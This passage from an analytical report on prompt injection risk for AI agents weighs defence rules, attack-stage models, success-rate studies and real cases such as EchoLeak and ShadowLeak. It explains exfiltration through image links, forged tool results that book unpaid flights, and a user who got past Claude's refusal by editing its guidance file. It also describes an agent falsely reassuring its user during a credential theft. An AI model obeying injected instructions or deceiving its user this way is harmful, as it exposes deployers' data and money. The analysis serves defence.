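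The rule covers the bank account fraud. The agent reads untrusted bids, has access to a sensitive system and can change it, so it has all three properties even without email. The rule would require a person to approve the change.

But the rule permits the first configuration, in which the agent reads untrusted text and has the rivals' confidential bids but can't send or change anything. A bidder can still corrupt the ranking. A hostile bid could make the agent play down a competitor's lower price, and a buyer who trusts the report would then sign a three-year contract with the wrong company. Meta says the rule doesn't cover what the company calls lower-consequence outcomes, including misinformation in the agent's response. A bad summary from an email assistant is probably a minor problem, but a buyer relies on the bid agent's summary to choose a supplier, so an error in it could cost the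 firm more than a leaked inbox.

An agent with only A and C, untrustworthy input and the power to change state, can also do damage without any private data. Suppose the purchasing department sets up a smaller agent to answer bidders' questions. It has the published tender documents, no private data, and permission to post notices on the public tender page. One bidder writes a question that makes the agent announce that the deadline has been extended by a week. The other bidders believe the notice, submit late and are disqualified. Willison made the general point about this pair in an update to *New prompt injection papers*, and regretted that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

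The phrase "in one session" also needs care. Meta lets an agent continue with a fresh context, or switch from one pair of properties to another partway through, if the switch breaks the attacker's path. In its example, an agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens them. A careless switch could still carry a hostile bidder's text into a session that was supposed to be free of it, for example if the agent saves a note about the bid and a later session with email access loads the note. The firm should treat any note written after the agent has read a bid as untrusted too.

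Neither test measures how much data is at risk, either. The first two configurations get the same result under both tests, although one puts six bids at risk and the other the whole contract archive. The tests are good for rejecting a design quickly, but a design that passes them isn't necessarily safe, and Meta describes its rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege.

### Attacks in stages

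Brodt and colleagues model how an attack unfolds over time. They use the term "promptware" for prompts that behave like malicious software, and adapt the "kill chain", an established way of describing a computer intrusion as a series of stages. Their version has seven:

1. **Initial access:** hostile text reaches the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model past a restriction that would otherwise stop it.
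3. **Reconnaissance:** the model, under the text's influence, examines what data and tools are available.
4. **Persistence:** the text survives into later sessions, either in the agent's memory or in a document that the application retrieves again.
5. **Command and control:** the application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
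7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a payment.

An attack can skip stages or combine them. Command and control is the most demanding stage because it requires persistence and an application that fetches untrusted content from the internet. Reconnaissance comes later than in an ordinary intrusion, where the attacker studies the target before breaking in. A hostile prompt can gather information from inside the application, so its author may not need to know which application will read it. The paper calls the second stage "jailbreaking", but it includes bypassing the deployer's instructions as well as the developer's safety rules.

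In the first configuration, an attack on the ranking needs initial access, probably some way past the instruction to score bids fairly, and the final action. The firm may file a winning bid in the archive with the contract, and the agent may retrieve it during the next tender. A hostile paragraph in that bid could then help the same supplier win again three years later. The third configuration allows lateral movement, because the agent can email colleagues whose own assistants read their mail. The agent can't browse the web in any of the three configurations, so command and control would be difficult unless it also reads replies to its emails.

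The researchers applied the model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None reached all seven stages, and nine reached five. The three cases from 2023 had two or three stages each, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 had at least four. The paper's count of cases with four or more stages is inconsistent. It is at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in the results table.

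The trend is probably real, since products gained memory and tools over those years, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers selected prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by other researchers, who have an incentive to show something more elaborate than last year's attack. Some of the stages are also easy to reach. An email waiting in a mailbox counts as persistence if the assistant might retrieve it, and for one flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, the paper lists the automatic retrieval of a document under privilege escalation. By that standard, a hostile bid in the tender folder could pass through four stages even if its author used only a simple attack.

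The number of stages doesn't measure the harm either. The Freysa attack had three stages and cost $47,000. The model is more useful for finding places to interrupt an attack. The paper argues that an application that lets hostile text in, but has no persistence, no route to other systems and no high-impact actions, is less risky than one that allows all seven stages. The pump manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep both losing and winning bids out of the agent's archive search, even if it can't stop a bidder from uploading something hostile.

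### The bid agent in three configurations

In the table, each configuration inherits the attackers, assets and controls of the one above it.

| What the agent can do | Possible attackers | Reachable assets | Worst outcome | Control that removes the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the submitted bids | Any bidder, including a sham one; an employee who can edit the bid folder | The six bids and the ranking | A three-year contract goes to the wrong supplier | Bidders enter prices and delivery times in a form, ordinary software calculates the ranking, and the buyer judges the rest from the original bids |
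| Also read the contract archive | Current and past suppliers whose documents are in the archive; an employee who can add to it | Current prices, discounts and contract terms | A bidder learns what the firm pays now and bids just below it | The report appears as plain text without images or links, and the buyer writes to bidders without copying from it |
| Also send email and change records | Criminals with no interest in supplying seals | Supplier records, bank details and the firm's email address | Payments go to a criminal, or the bids and contracts leave by email | No session that has read a bid or an archived document can send email or change records; a buyer sends the emails, and finance confirms new bank details by telephone |

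The controls in the first row remove the hostile bid's influence on the award, but they don't stop a bidder from lying. A company can still enter a false delivery time in the form, as it could have done on paper, and the firm can deal with that in the contract. The controls also keep the agent from doing the work that probably justified buying it. The agent can still help the buyer find a clause or translate a certificate, as long as the buyer checks the original before relying on the answer.

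The second row depends on people as well as software. Suppose an unsuccessful bidder asks for feedback and the buyer replies with two paragraphs pasted from the agent's report. If a hostile bid has made the agent work the current seal price into those paragraphs, the buyer has now sent that price to the bidder. Neither the three-part test nor the Rule of Two would have flagged the agent, because it couldn't send anything itself.

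For the third configuration, the firm might prefer a milder control, such as allowing email only to colleagues, but the assistant could still send the hostile text to a colleague whose own assistant has wider permissions. The firm could also require human approval, though Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it. A buyer who has approved forty routine reminders in a morning is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Removing the tools is cruder, but it works even if the model follows every instruction in the hostile bid and nobody notices.

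The table goes out of date whenever somebody changes the agent. For example, a manager might later add web search to the first configuration so that the agent can look up bidders' credit ratings. Each search sends words to an outside server, although the manager sees it only as a way for the agent to read more. If the agent can also open a page that a bidder chooses, it can send the other five prices to that page's server by including them in the web address.

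## How often attacks succeed and how the risk is ranked

Published attack success rates for AI agents range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from researchers' choices about who attacks, where the hostile text enters and what counts as success. In one 2026 test, hundreds of people competed to mislead agents in prepared scenarios. In another that year, researchers ran a fixed set of attacks against a working agent with real email and chat accounts. Neither test measured how often attackers target real companies.

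### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with a $40,000 prize pool. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools such as email or online shopping, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

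In each scenario the agent had a harmless task, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. In one example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has written a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios an attack also had to stay hidden. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply showed any sign of the attack. The user in the example would get a normal-looking summary and miss the deadline.

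The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. At least some attacks succeeded against each of the 13 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate at 8.5%, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had 4.8%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.3%, Sonnet 4.5 had 1.0% and Opus 4.5 had 0.5%. The organisers left a trial round of four scenarios out of these rates, so they cover 37 scenarios, or 29 for models that can't read images.

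The 0.5% average makes Opus 4.5 look safer than it was. Participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The average offers little reassurance to a deployer whose agent resembles one of those 13, because it also includes the 24 scenarios where no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded.

Attacks succeeded most often against tool-using agents (4.8%), followed by computer-using agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real coding sessions, whereas a language model made up some of the tool results in the tool-using scenarios. They suspect this realism lowered the success rate for coding, perhaps because models had seen similar material in safety training. If so, the more artificial scenarios made agents look easier to mislead than they would be in real use.

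A model's resistance to attack depended more on which company had trained it than on how capable it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, higher scores went with slightly lower attack success rates, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance, so deployers can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to attack.

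Some of the developers were involved in the competition, and Anthropic, whose Opus 4.5 had the best result, proposed it. This is a reason for some caution about the results, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants and gave the full data to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their results are an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message and don't measure how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text. They also knew which action they had to trigger, down to details such as the identifier of the email to mark as read. A real attacker would usually have to find out or guess these things.

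The organisers also had vendors turn off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output. They turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for all but three models. They later tested Kimi K2 on attacks that had already worked at least once, and the attacks succeeded in 30% of cases with reasoning and 35% without.

Other features of the competition lowered the rates, though. The 3% includes every draft, even those that participants never submitted for a verdict. They saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attempts succeeded. Participants also couldn't send a follow-up message that built on the agent's first reply.

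The requirement to stay hidden lowered the rates most clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply also met the organisers' criteria in only about half of those cases, so its rate was 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply met the criteria in 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate. If the action is a payment to a criminal's account, the company has lost the money even if the agent reports the payment afterwards.

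A skilled attacker with the same information and no need for secrecy could well exceed these rates, so they are an "upper bound" only in terms of how much the attackers knew.

### LivePI, a test on a working agent

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked OpenClaw, the agent that criminals had targeted with malicious add-ons. They installed it on a rented server and connected it to test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and to a real cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. They could therefore check whether the agent had actually sent an email or moved money, which isn't always possible in a simulation.

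The researchers prepared 169 attacks, each combining an entry point, a technique and one of five goals: sending out information about cryptocurrency wallets, turning off the firewall, running the attacker's program, forwarding a summary of private email, or transferring cryptocurrency. An attack succeeded if the hostile text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal, whether or not the attack stayed hidden. A language model judged the results, and the researchers checked for traces such as sent emails and transaction records.

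Across the five models they tried in OpenClaw, total success rates ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%. The entry point made a much larger difference than the model:

| Entry point | Attacks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Document on the agent's computer | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
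| Link to a code project | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All attacks | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Zhao and colleagues traced the group-chat result to OpenClaw's code, which labelled group members' messages as the user's own when passing them to the model, but labelled emails and web pages as tool results. The attacker could therefore make requests without disguising them. This worked even from an account that OpenClaw had never approved and that couldn't message the agent privately. It is still an adversarial prompt attack, because a stranger in a group chat has no authority over the agent, but the fault lies mostly in the software around the model.

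The totals also depend heavily on how many attacks the researchers wrote for each entry point. Email, documents and web posts account for 150 of the 169. Weighting all five rows equally would raise the range from 10.7%–29.6% to about 30%–52%. Without the group-chat attacks, Opus 4.6 would have failed in three of 154 cases, or about 2%. The most relevant figure depends on where a company uses its agent. The group-chat row doesn't apply to a company that never puts its agent in a group chat, but it is almost the only row that matters to one that runs its agent mainly through Slack.

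Some of the rows also cover only a few attempts. All four attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex through code projects succeeded, but a true success rate of about 50% would produce that result one time in sixteen. None of the 50 attacks on Opus 4.6 through documents succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet published repeated runs or confidence intervals.

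### Why the two tests disagree

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts in the competition, and its successor, Opus 4.6, failed in 10.7% of LivePI's attacks. The two tests differed too much for a direct comparison of the models. Of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat, where OpenClaw had mislabelled the attacker as the user. The competition had no equivalent fault. LivePI also counted attacks that the user could have noticed.

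Taken alone, the difference in what attackers knew should have had the opposite effect and given LivePI the lower success rates. The competitors saw each agent's conversation and could revise their text after a failure, while LivePI's attacks came from templates written in advance and were not revised.

Measured success rates also depend on how researchers collect their attacks. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them against all the models, including the one each attack had originally beaten. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 45% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 2.5%, both about five times their competition rates. The same models failed more often because this set excluded attempts that had not worked in the competition.

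Success depended even more on which model an attack had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest targets, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model only with old attacks that beat weak ones can therefore make it look almost invulnerable.

The broad technique seems to matter less. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, giving the agent forged reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, not far above the 3% average. Particular wording can evidently do much better than its general category, since one participant's template, which presented the task as a simulation with its own controls, produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

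### Results for newer models

Developers have since released successors to most of the models in both tests. In the test with 2,679 collected attacks, Gemini 3 Pro failed in 16% of cases, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is some evidence of progress between generations. But participants wrote those attacks against older models, and many of the attacks that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro came from participants targeting it directly. No participants targeted Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison overstates its improvement by an unknown amount.

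Developers report their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Zhao and colleagues, the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming) and further tests with adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and web browsing. ART grew out of a competition with 1.8 million submissions and covers breaches of confidentiality, unauthorised payments and malicious code, among other things. Its owners keep most of the attacks private so that developers can't train models to pass the benchmark.

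Keeping the benchmark private makes it harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. Its scores are useful for comparing two models that faced the same attacks, ideally with the same number of tries. They are a poor estimate of a deployer's risk because the developer doesn't know what the deployer has connected the model to. LivePI's group-chat attacks, for example, would have succeeded on all five models regardless of what their system cards reported.

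Nakibly and Babo's results for the latest models are more encouraging. They replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub against five models, and four never complied. But those attackers had mostly written one message and moved on. The competition suggests that people who keep trying do better, even against models that reject nearly everything.

### Small rates and many attempts

Even a success rate of 0.5% looks alarming over repeated attempts. If each of *n* attempts independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.5%, that chance is 5% after ten attempts, 22% after 50, 63% after 200 and over 99% after 1,000. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, it is 59% after ten.

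Dziemian and colleagues similarly point out that low success rates still matter for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day. But *n* in the formula counts only hostile inputs, and most inputs are harmless. On public GitHub, about one item in 3.3 million was an attack. An agent that read 5,000 items a day there would encounter an attack about once every two years, and would probably resist it. That background rate doesn't apply to a company that an attacker has chosen as a target, and nobody has measured the equivalent rate for private email.

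The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, an assumption that failed badly in the competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have beaten the model in about 30 scenarios, but they beat it in 13.

The shortfall is partly because participants spent more effort on some scenarios than others. Some scenarios were presumably also much harder, so another hundred attempts on them would have achieved very little. Whenever the chance of success varies between targets, using the average in the formula overstates how many targets will be compromised.

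Learning should have the opposite effect, since an attacker who studies each failure ought to improve. The evidence is mixed. For every model in the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants as a group did not become steadily more effective. Some stretches were steeper, and Dziemian and colleagues think these may mark when someone found a good template and reused it.

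Attempts depend on each other most clearly when an attacker reuses a successful attack. When attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model were repeated on the same model, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, a new attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, while a repeat of a successful one had about a 1 in 2 chance.

Suppose an attacker sends the same untested message to 200 companies that use the same model in the same product. If 1% of such messages work, and those succeed half the time, the average success rate is 0.5%. There is a 1% chance that about 100 companies will fall victim and a 99% chance that none will. The formula, using the average rate, instead gives a 63% chance that at least one will. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but an insurer would view the two risks very differently.

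An attacker with their own copy of the product can test several hundred drafts on it without the target companies noticing, then send only one that works. The 0.5% then reflects how much testing the attacker must do, and the real attack's chance of success may be closer to one half. That chance will be lower if the target has filters, tools or instructions that the attacker's copy lacks. A bidder who gets a single upload to the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent is therefore much more dangerous if the firm uses a standard product that anyone can buy.

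Many real attackers won't have the patience or money to try hundreds of drafts, and may go elsewhere if a model resists 199 out of 200.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

Security teams often use ranked lists to decide what to work on, and OWASP's is probably the best known for applications built on language models. In the August 2026 edition, prompt injection again came first, sensitive information disclosure came second, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, the remaining risks, in order, were supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (running up excessive computing costs), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the search technology behind retrieval, and improper output handling.

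Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company that interviewed the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson. The team built automated classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 contained enough detail to sort into categories. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the ranking.

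The practitioners' vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project's leaders said they limited the weight of incidents so that one unusual year of data could not override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered a quarter enough to move a risk up or down when the votes and incidents differed widely.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Invicti reports that misinformation, meaning wrong output that people or software rely on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. It finished seventh overall.

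The weighting can't fully explain why prompt injection stayed in first place. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which votes and incidents fully agreed. If it came second on both measures, its average position was 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote but eleventh at best in the incident data, so its weighted average position would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which is worse. OWASP must therefore have used something other than average positions, perhaps scores that give more weight to a large lead in the vote, or adjusted the ranking by judgement.

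### Strong defences or an overrated threat

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls the "defense effect". In the report's words, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public count understates a risk that experienced teams already spend substantial money to contain.

OWASP's explanation is possible. A city with a good fire brigade still has a serious fire risk, even if few buildings burn down. But we can check this for fire brigades by counting calls and comparing cities. OWASP's explanation would need similar evidence, such as figures for blocked attacks or a comparison of similar companies with strong and weak defences.

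Without that support, the argument fits almost any count. A high number of prompt injection incidents would have shown that the threat was serious, and a low number apparently shows that people are fighting it hard. For misinformation, however, OWASP took the high count as a sign that voters had underestimated the problem. Both readings may be correct, but the incident counts were a weak test of the vote if prompt injection would have stayed first regardless.

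Other remarks from people close to the list also cast doubt on the idea that defences are strong. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. OWASP advises limiting what a fooled model can do rather than trying to build one that can't be fooled. Excessive agency rose to third place, and by several accounts votes and incidents agreed on it. Limits on access could stop hostile text from causing an incident even when it misleads a model, but they can't be very widespread if systems with too much access are causing so many recorded incidents. The defence effect may hold for few teams beyond the experienced ones that OWASP mentions.

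Under-reporting is a more plausible explanation. Public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in widely used products, so an attack on one company's private assistant may never be listed. The victim may not notice the attack either. Participants in the competition produced thousands of attacks that left no sign in the agent's reply.

Incidents are also hard to label because OWASP's list mixes causes, such as prompt injection, with results, such as disclosure, and with conditions that make things worse, such as excessive agency. If a hostile email makes the pump manufacturer's assistant send a contract to a stranger, the incident is prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency at once. A news report would lead with the leaked contract and might not mention the email, so a classifier that read the report could easily choose disclosure. This could hide many injections,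 but nobody can tell how many from the totals. Another 1,075 records had too little detail to classify.

The sceptical explanation is that practitioners overrate the threat. Prompt injection has headed every edition of the list, and people tend to vote for the danger they have heard most about. It also attracts specialists more than wrong answers do, because it is an interesting problem with no complete fix. Some of those specialists have a commercial interest as well. In its September press release, OWASP (2026) named four companies as new sponsors and quoted executives from several firms that sell security for AI systems. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. None of this shows that anybody voted dishonestly, but people who sell protection against attacks spend a lot of time thinking about them, and may rank them higher as a result.

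The sceptics' best evidence comes from searches of the web and GitHub, in which both teams found very few serious attempts at theft. If companies were holding off many attacks, some should have been visible there. However, the searches covered only public text, and an attacker who wants a company's contracts has more reason to send an email than to post on GitHub.

Every model failed in both controlled tests, including the best available at the time. This is evidence against the strongest sceptical position, that the weakness itself is exaggerated. Sceptics can still fairly say that a weakness can be real and common without many people exploiting it yet. Advait Patel, a security engineer, drew a similar distinction when he told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm.

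The count is also low because most systems in use until recently could only produce text, and an injection that makes a chatbot say something silly is rarely recorded in an incident database. This could keep the count low even if defences were weak and practitioners had judged the risk correctly. Agents that can spend money or change records are newer, and only a minority of companies have begun to use them widely. If incidents lag behind deployment, as they did with SQL injection, practitioners may be right about the future even though the record doesn't yet support them.

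Poor records and limited deployment probably explain more of the gap than strong defences do. First place on the list is therefore a forecast by informed people, some of whom have commercial interests, and not evidence that prompt injection causes the most damage today. The list also ranks risks for language-model applications in general. A company whose chatbot has no access to private data or tools should probably worry more about misinformation. The pump manufacturer should worry about prompt injection mainly because its agent can send email and change bank details.

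### What surveys can show

Surveying companies about whether they have suffered an attack seems like a shortcut. Executives can answer some questions well, such as roughly whether their company uses agents, whether it has a policy on them and whether its security budget has gone up. They also know what worries them, which is worth measuring because it affects what they buy.

They are much less likely to know whether an attack has succeeded. The director of the pump manufacturer might say no because nobody has noticed that a bidder's hidden text changed last year's ranking. Or the director might say yes because an employee pasted a contract into a public chatbot or the assistant cancelled an order by mistake, though neither is an attack. Answers to a question about "AI security incidents" would include both of these mistakes but not the bidder's attack.

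Who answers a survey matters at least as much. The McKinsey and Census Bureau surveys disagree widely even on how many organisations use AI. Most people can say whether their own employer uses it, but questions about hidden attacks are harder to answer. Figures also tend to lose their context as people repeat them. For example, Dziemian and colleagues introduce their competition by claiming that 88% of organisations now use AI, a figure from an earlier McKinsey survey of 1,993 participants.

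Surveys of a security vendor's customers overrepresent companies that have had an incident or fear one, because those companies are more likely to buy protection. Such a survey can show what these customers experience and which products they use, but its results can't be applied to companies in general. The vendor also chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

Vendors can also count the attacks their products block, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But the count includes everything a product flags, and a flag may be wrong. When Nakibly and Babo tried keyword matching on GitHub, nearly all the matches were false alarms. A customer can't tell how much of a vendor's total is made up of similar mistakes.

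## What harm a successful attack does in different industries

The harm from an attack depends on what a company's AI system can read and do. The same hostile email could expose one company's price list and make another lose its internet domain. Published cases fall into three types, which differ in how much they prove. In a demonstration, researchers make an attack work on a real product or a test system. In an attempt, someone attacks a real target, but there is no evidence that it worked. In a confirmed loss, a victim has lost something. Nearly all of the best-known cases are demonstrations or attempts.

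### Confidential information

Microsoft 365 Copilot can answer an employee's questions from the employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending the employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025) that the email contained no malicious code. Its instructions read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the text to the attacker. Microsoft's settings blocked images from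 unknown websites, but the request passed through one of Microsoft's own services, which the settings allowed.

The attacker could reach only what the employee could open. That might be very little for a trainee, but a finance director's files could include every contract in the company. Reddy and Gujral call the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, though the victim does have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email.

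Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. The company reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. EchoLeak is therefore a research demonstration, although Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in production.

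Severity scores are no guide to actual losses either. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, but both scores describe what an attacker could have done. The same paper covers ShadowLeak, a demonstration attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, which compiles reports from the web and the user's connected accounts. Hidden instructions in an email made Deep Research search the user's Gmail inbox and send sensitive data to an outside address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own logs. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August.

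Reprompt, another attack on a Microsoft Copilot product, became public in January 2026. It did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a company that reads about a flaw in "Copilot" should first check which Copilot product is affected.

In another demonstration, Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, moved data from one ChatGPT account to another, as TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated spaces on OpenAI's servers. The containers could not contact each other directly, but they could all leave data in the same internal store of software packages. The victim first had to use a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker. ChatGPT then fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account, left it in the store for the attacker, and answered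 the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has since closed this route.

The harm from a leak varies by industry. The price the pump manufacturer pays for seals is worth much less to a competitor once the contract ends, but a hospital patient's diagnosis stays sensitive for life. A law firm might have to tell a client that the other side could have read the client's legal strategy, and perhaps withdraw from the case. None of these organizations can take back leaked information, so fixing the vulnerability protects only against future leaks.

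### Stolen credentials and unpaid flights

Coding agents are attractive targets because they often run on a developer's computer with the developer's own access. That computer may hold keys, which work like passwords for cloud accounts and software services. An attacker who steals a key no longer needs the agent, because the key works even after the developer closes the session, until somebody cancels it.

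People have tried this on real projects, including in 19 of the attacks Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish news report, describes other routes, through three flaws that Check Point Research found in Claude Code. A hidden setting in a project's files could run an attacker's command as soon as the agent opened the project. Another file could connect the agent to a malicious tool server without warning the developer. The third flaw could route the developer's session through an attacker's server and expose logins and keys. All three now have fixes.

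In the first of these, the software ran the command because of a settings file. The attacker did not have to mislead the model, so this was not really a prompt attack. But coding agents also read plain-language guidance in project files and treat it as trustworthy. A developer who downloads a stranger's project may therefore download instructions for the agent along with the code.

Check Point's clearest example of real damage involved such a guidance file, but the attacker was the agent's own user. According to ETN, one person used Claude Code to break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first, so the attacker put instructions for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) into the file the agent reads at the start of each session. After that, over 34 sessions, the attacker's 1,088 commands led to 5,317 by the AI. The attacker used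 another model, GPT-4.1, to analyse the stolen data.

According to Check Point, this is a confirmed loss, and it shows the harm a jailbreak can do. But the attacker was using the AI, not the agencies, so the attempts on GitHub are more useful to a company that wants to know what could happen to its own coding agent.

Some developers expose keys without any attack. Check Point examined about 46,500 published software packages and found that 428 included Claude Code's local settings file by accident. Roughly 33 of those files, about one in 13, still contained working credentials. Few packages were affected, but a single key may open an account that thousands of other companies depend on.

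The agent may also falsely reassure the user. Straiker, a company that sells AI security, demonstrated credential theft through Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents. The user asked the agent to deal with recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. Straiker considered the theft less dangerous than the agent's replies, which persuaded the user that nothing suspicious was happening. This would give the thief more time, because a user who believes the replies won't cancel the stolen credentials.

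An attack on an agent that handles payments can directly cost the business that deploys it money. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, describes an attack on Varda, a travel agent that searches for flights, takes payments and makes bookings. The attacker, a customer, first learns from ordinary conversation which tools the agent has and in what order it uses them. The customer then adds forged tool results and assistant messages to the chat, and the agent books the flight without payment.

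Varda is fictional. Amit, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, invented it to represent a typical design, so the scenario is weaker evidence than a test on a working product. But it shows why the harm depends on the software behind the model. The attack fails if the booking system independently looks up the transaction and finds that the customer hasn't paid.

At least one attack has caused a confirmed loss of money. In 2024, somebody talked the Freysa agent into handing over $47,000. But Freysa was a public game that invited people to try, and no bank would give an agent control of a wallet on those terms. The case shows that a model can make an unauthorised payment, but it gives very little evidence of how often companies lose money this way.

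How much a company could lose depends partly on whether it can reverse the transaction. A travel company can cancel a ticket if it notices the attack before the plane leaves, but nobody can normally reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. If a hostile bid changed the seal supplier's bank details in the pump manufacturer's records, the loss could include every invoice paid before the real supplier asked about the missing payments.

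### Hiring decisions

An attack can corrupt a decision without taking any data or changing any record, so the person who loses out may never find out why. In hiring, for instance, an honest applicant gets the same rejection letter whether the chosen candidate was better qualified or had put hidden text in a résumé.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software would extract from a file but a person would not see, such as white letters on a white page or type one point high. The résumés dated from July 2019 to December 2025 and came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that took part in the research.

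Their main detector first applied rules about the size and colour of the text and how much ink it would leave on the page. A language model then judged whether each hidden passage was an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a leftover from a template. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

The researchers call this a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some cases. But they also estimated from manual checks that 86% of its flags were correct, which would leave about 1,750 real cases if that rate held for the whole collection. They then checked 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. With a sample that small, the detectors could still have missed up to about 3% of the résumés they passed, which would be more than twice as many as they flagged. The true figure could be somewhat below 1% or well above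 it.

More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction. They were mostly lists of skills, with some invented experience and requirements copied from job adverts. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection. It was already present in 2019, when it was probably aimed at older software that counted keywords. Applicants are entitled to claim skills, so by the test of authority a hidden list is closer to a lie than to an attack, though it is unusually sneaky because the recruiter can't see it.

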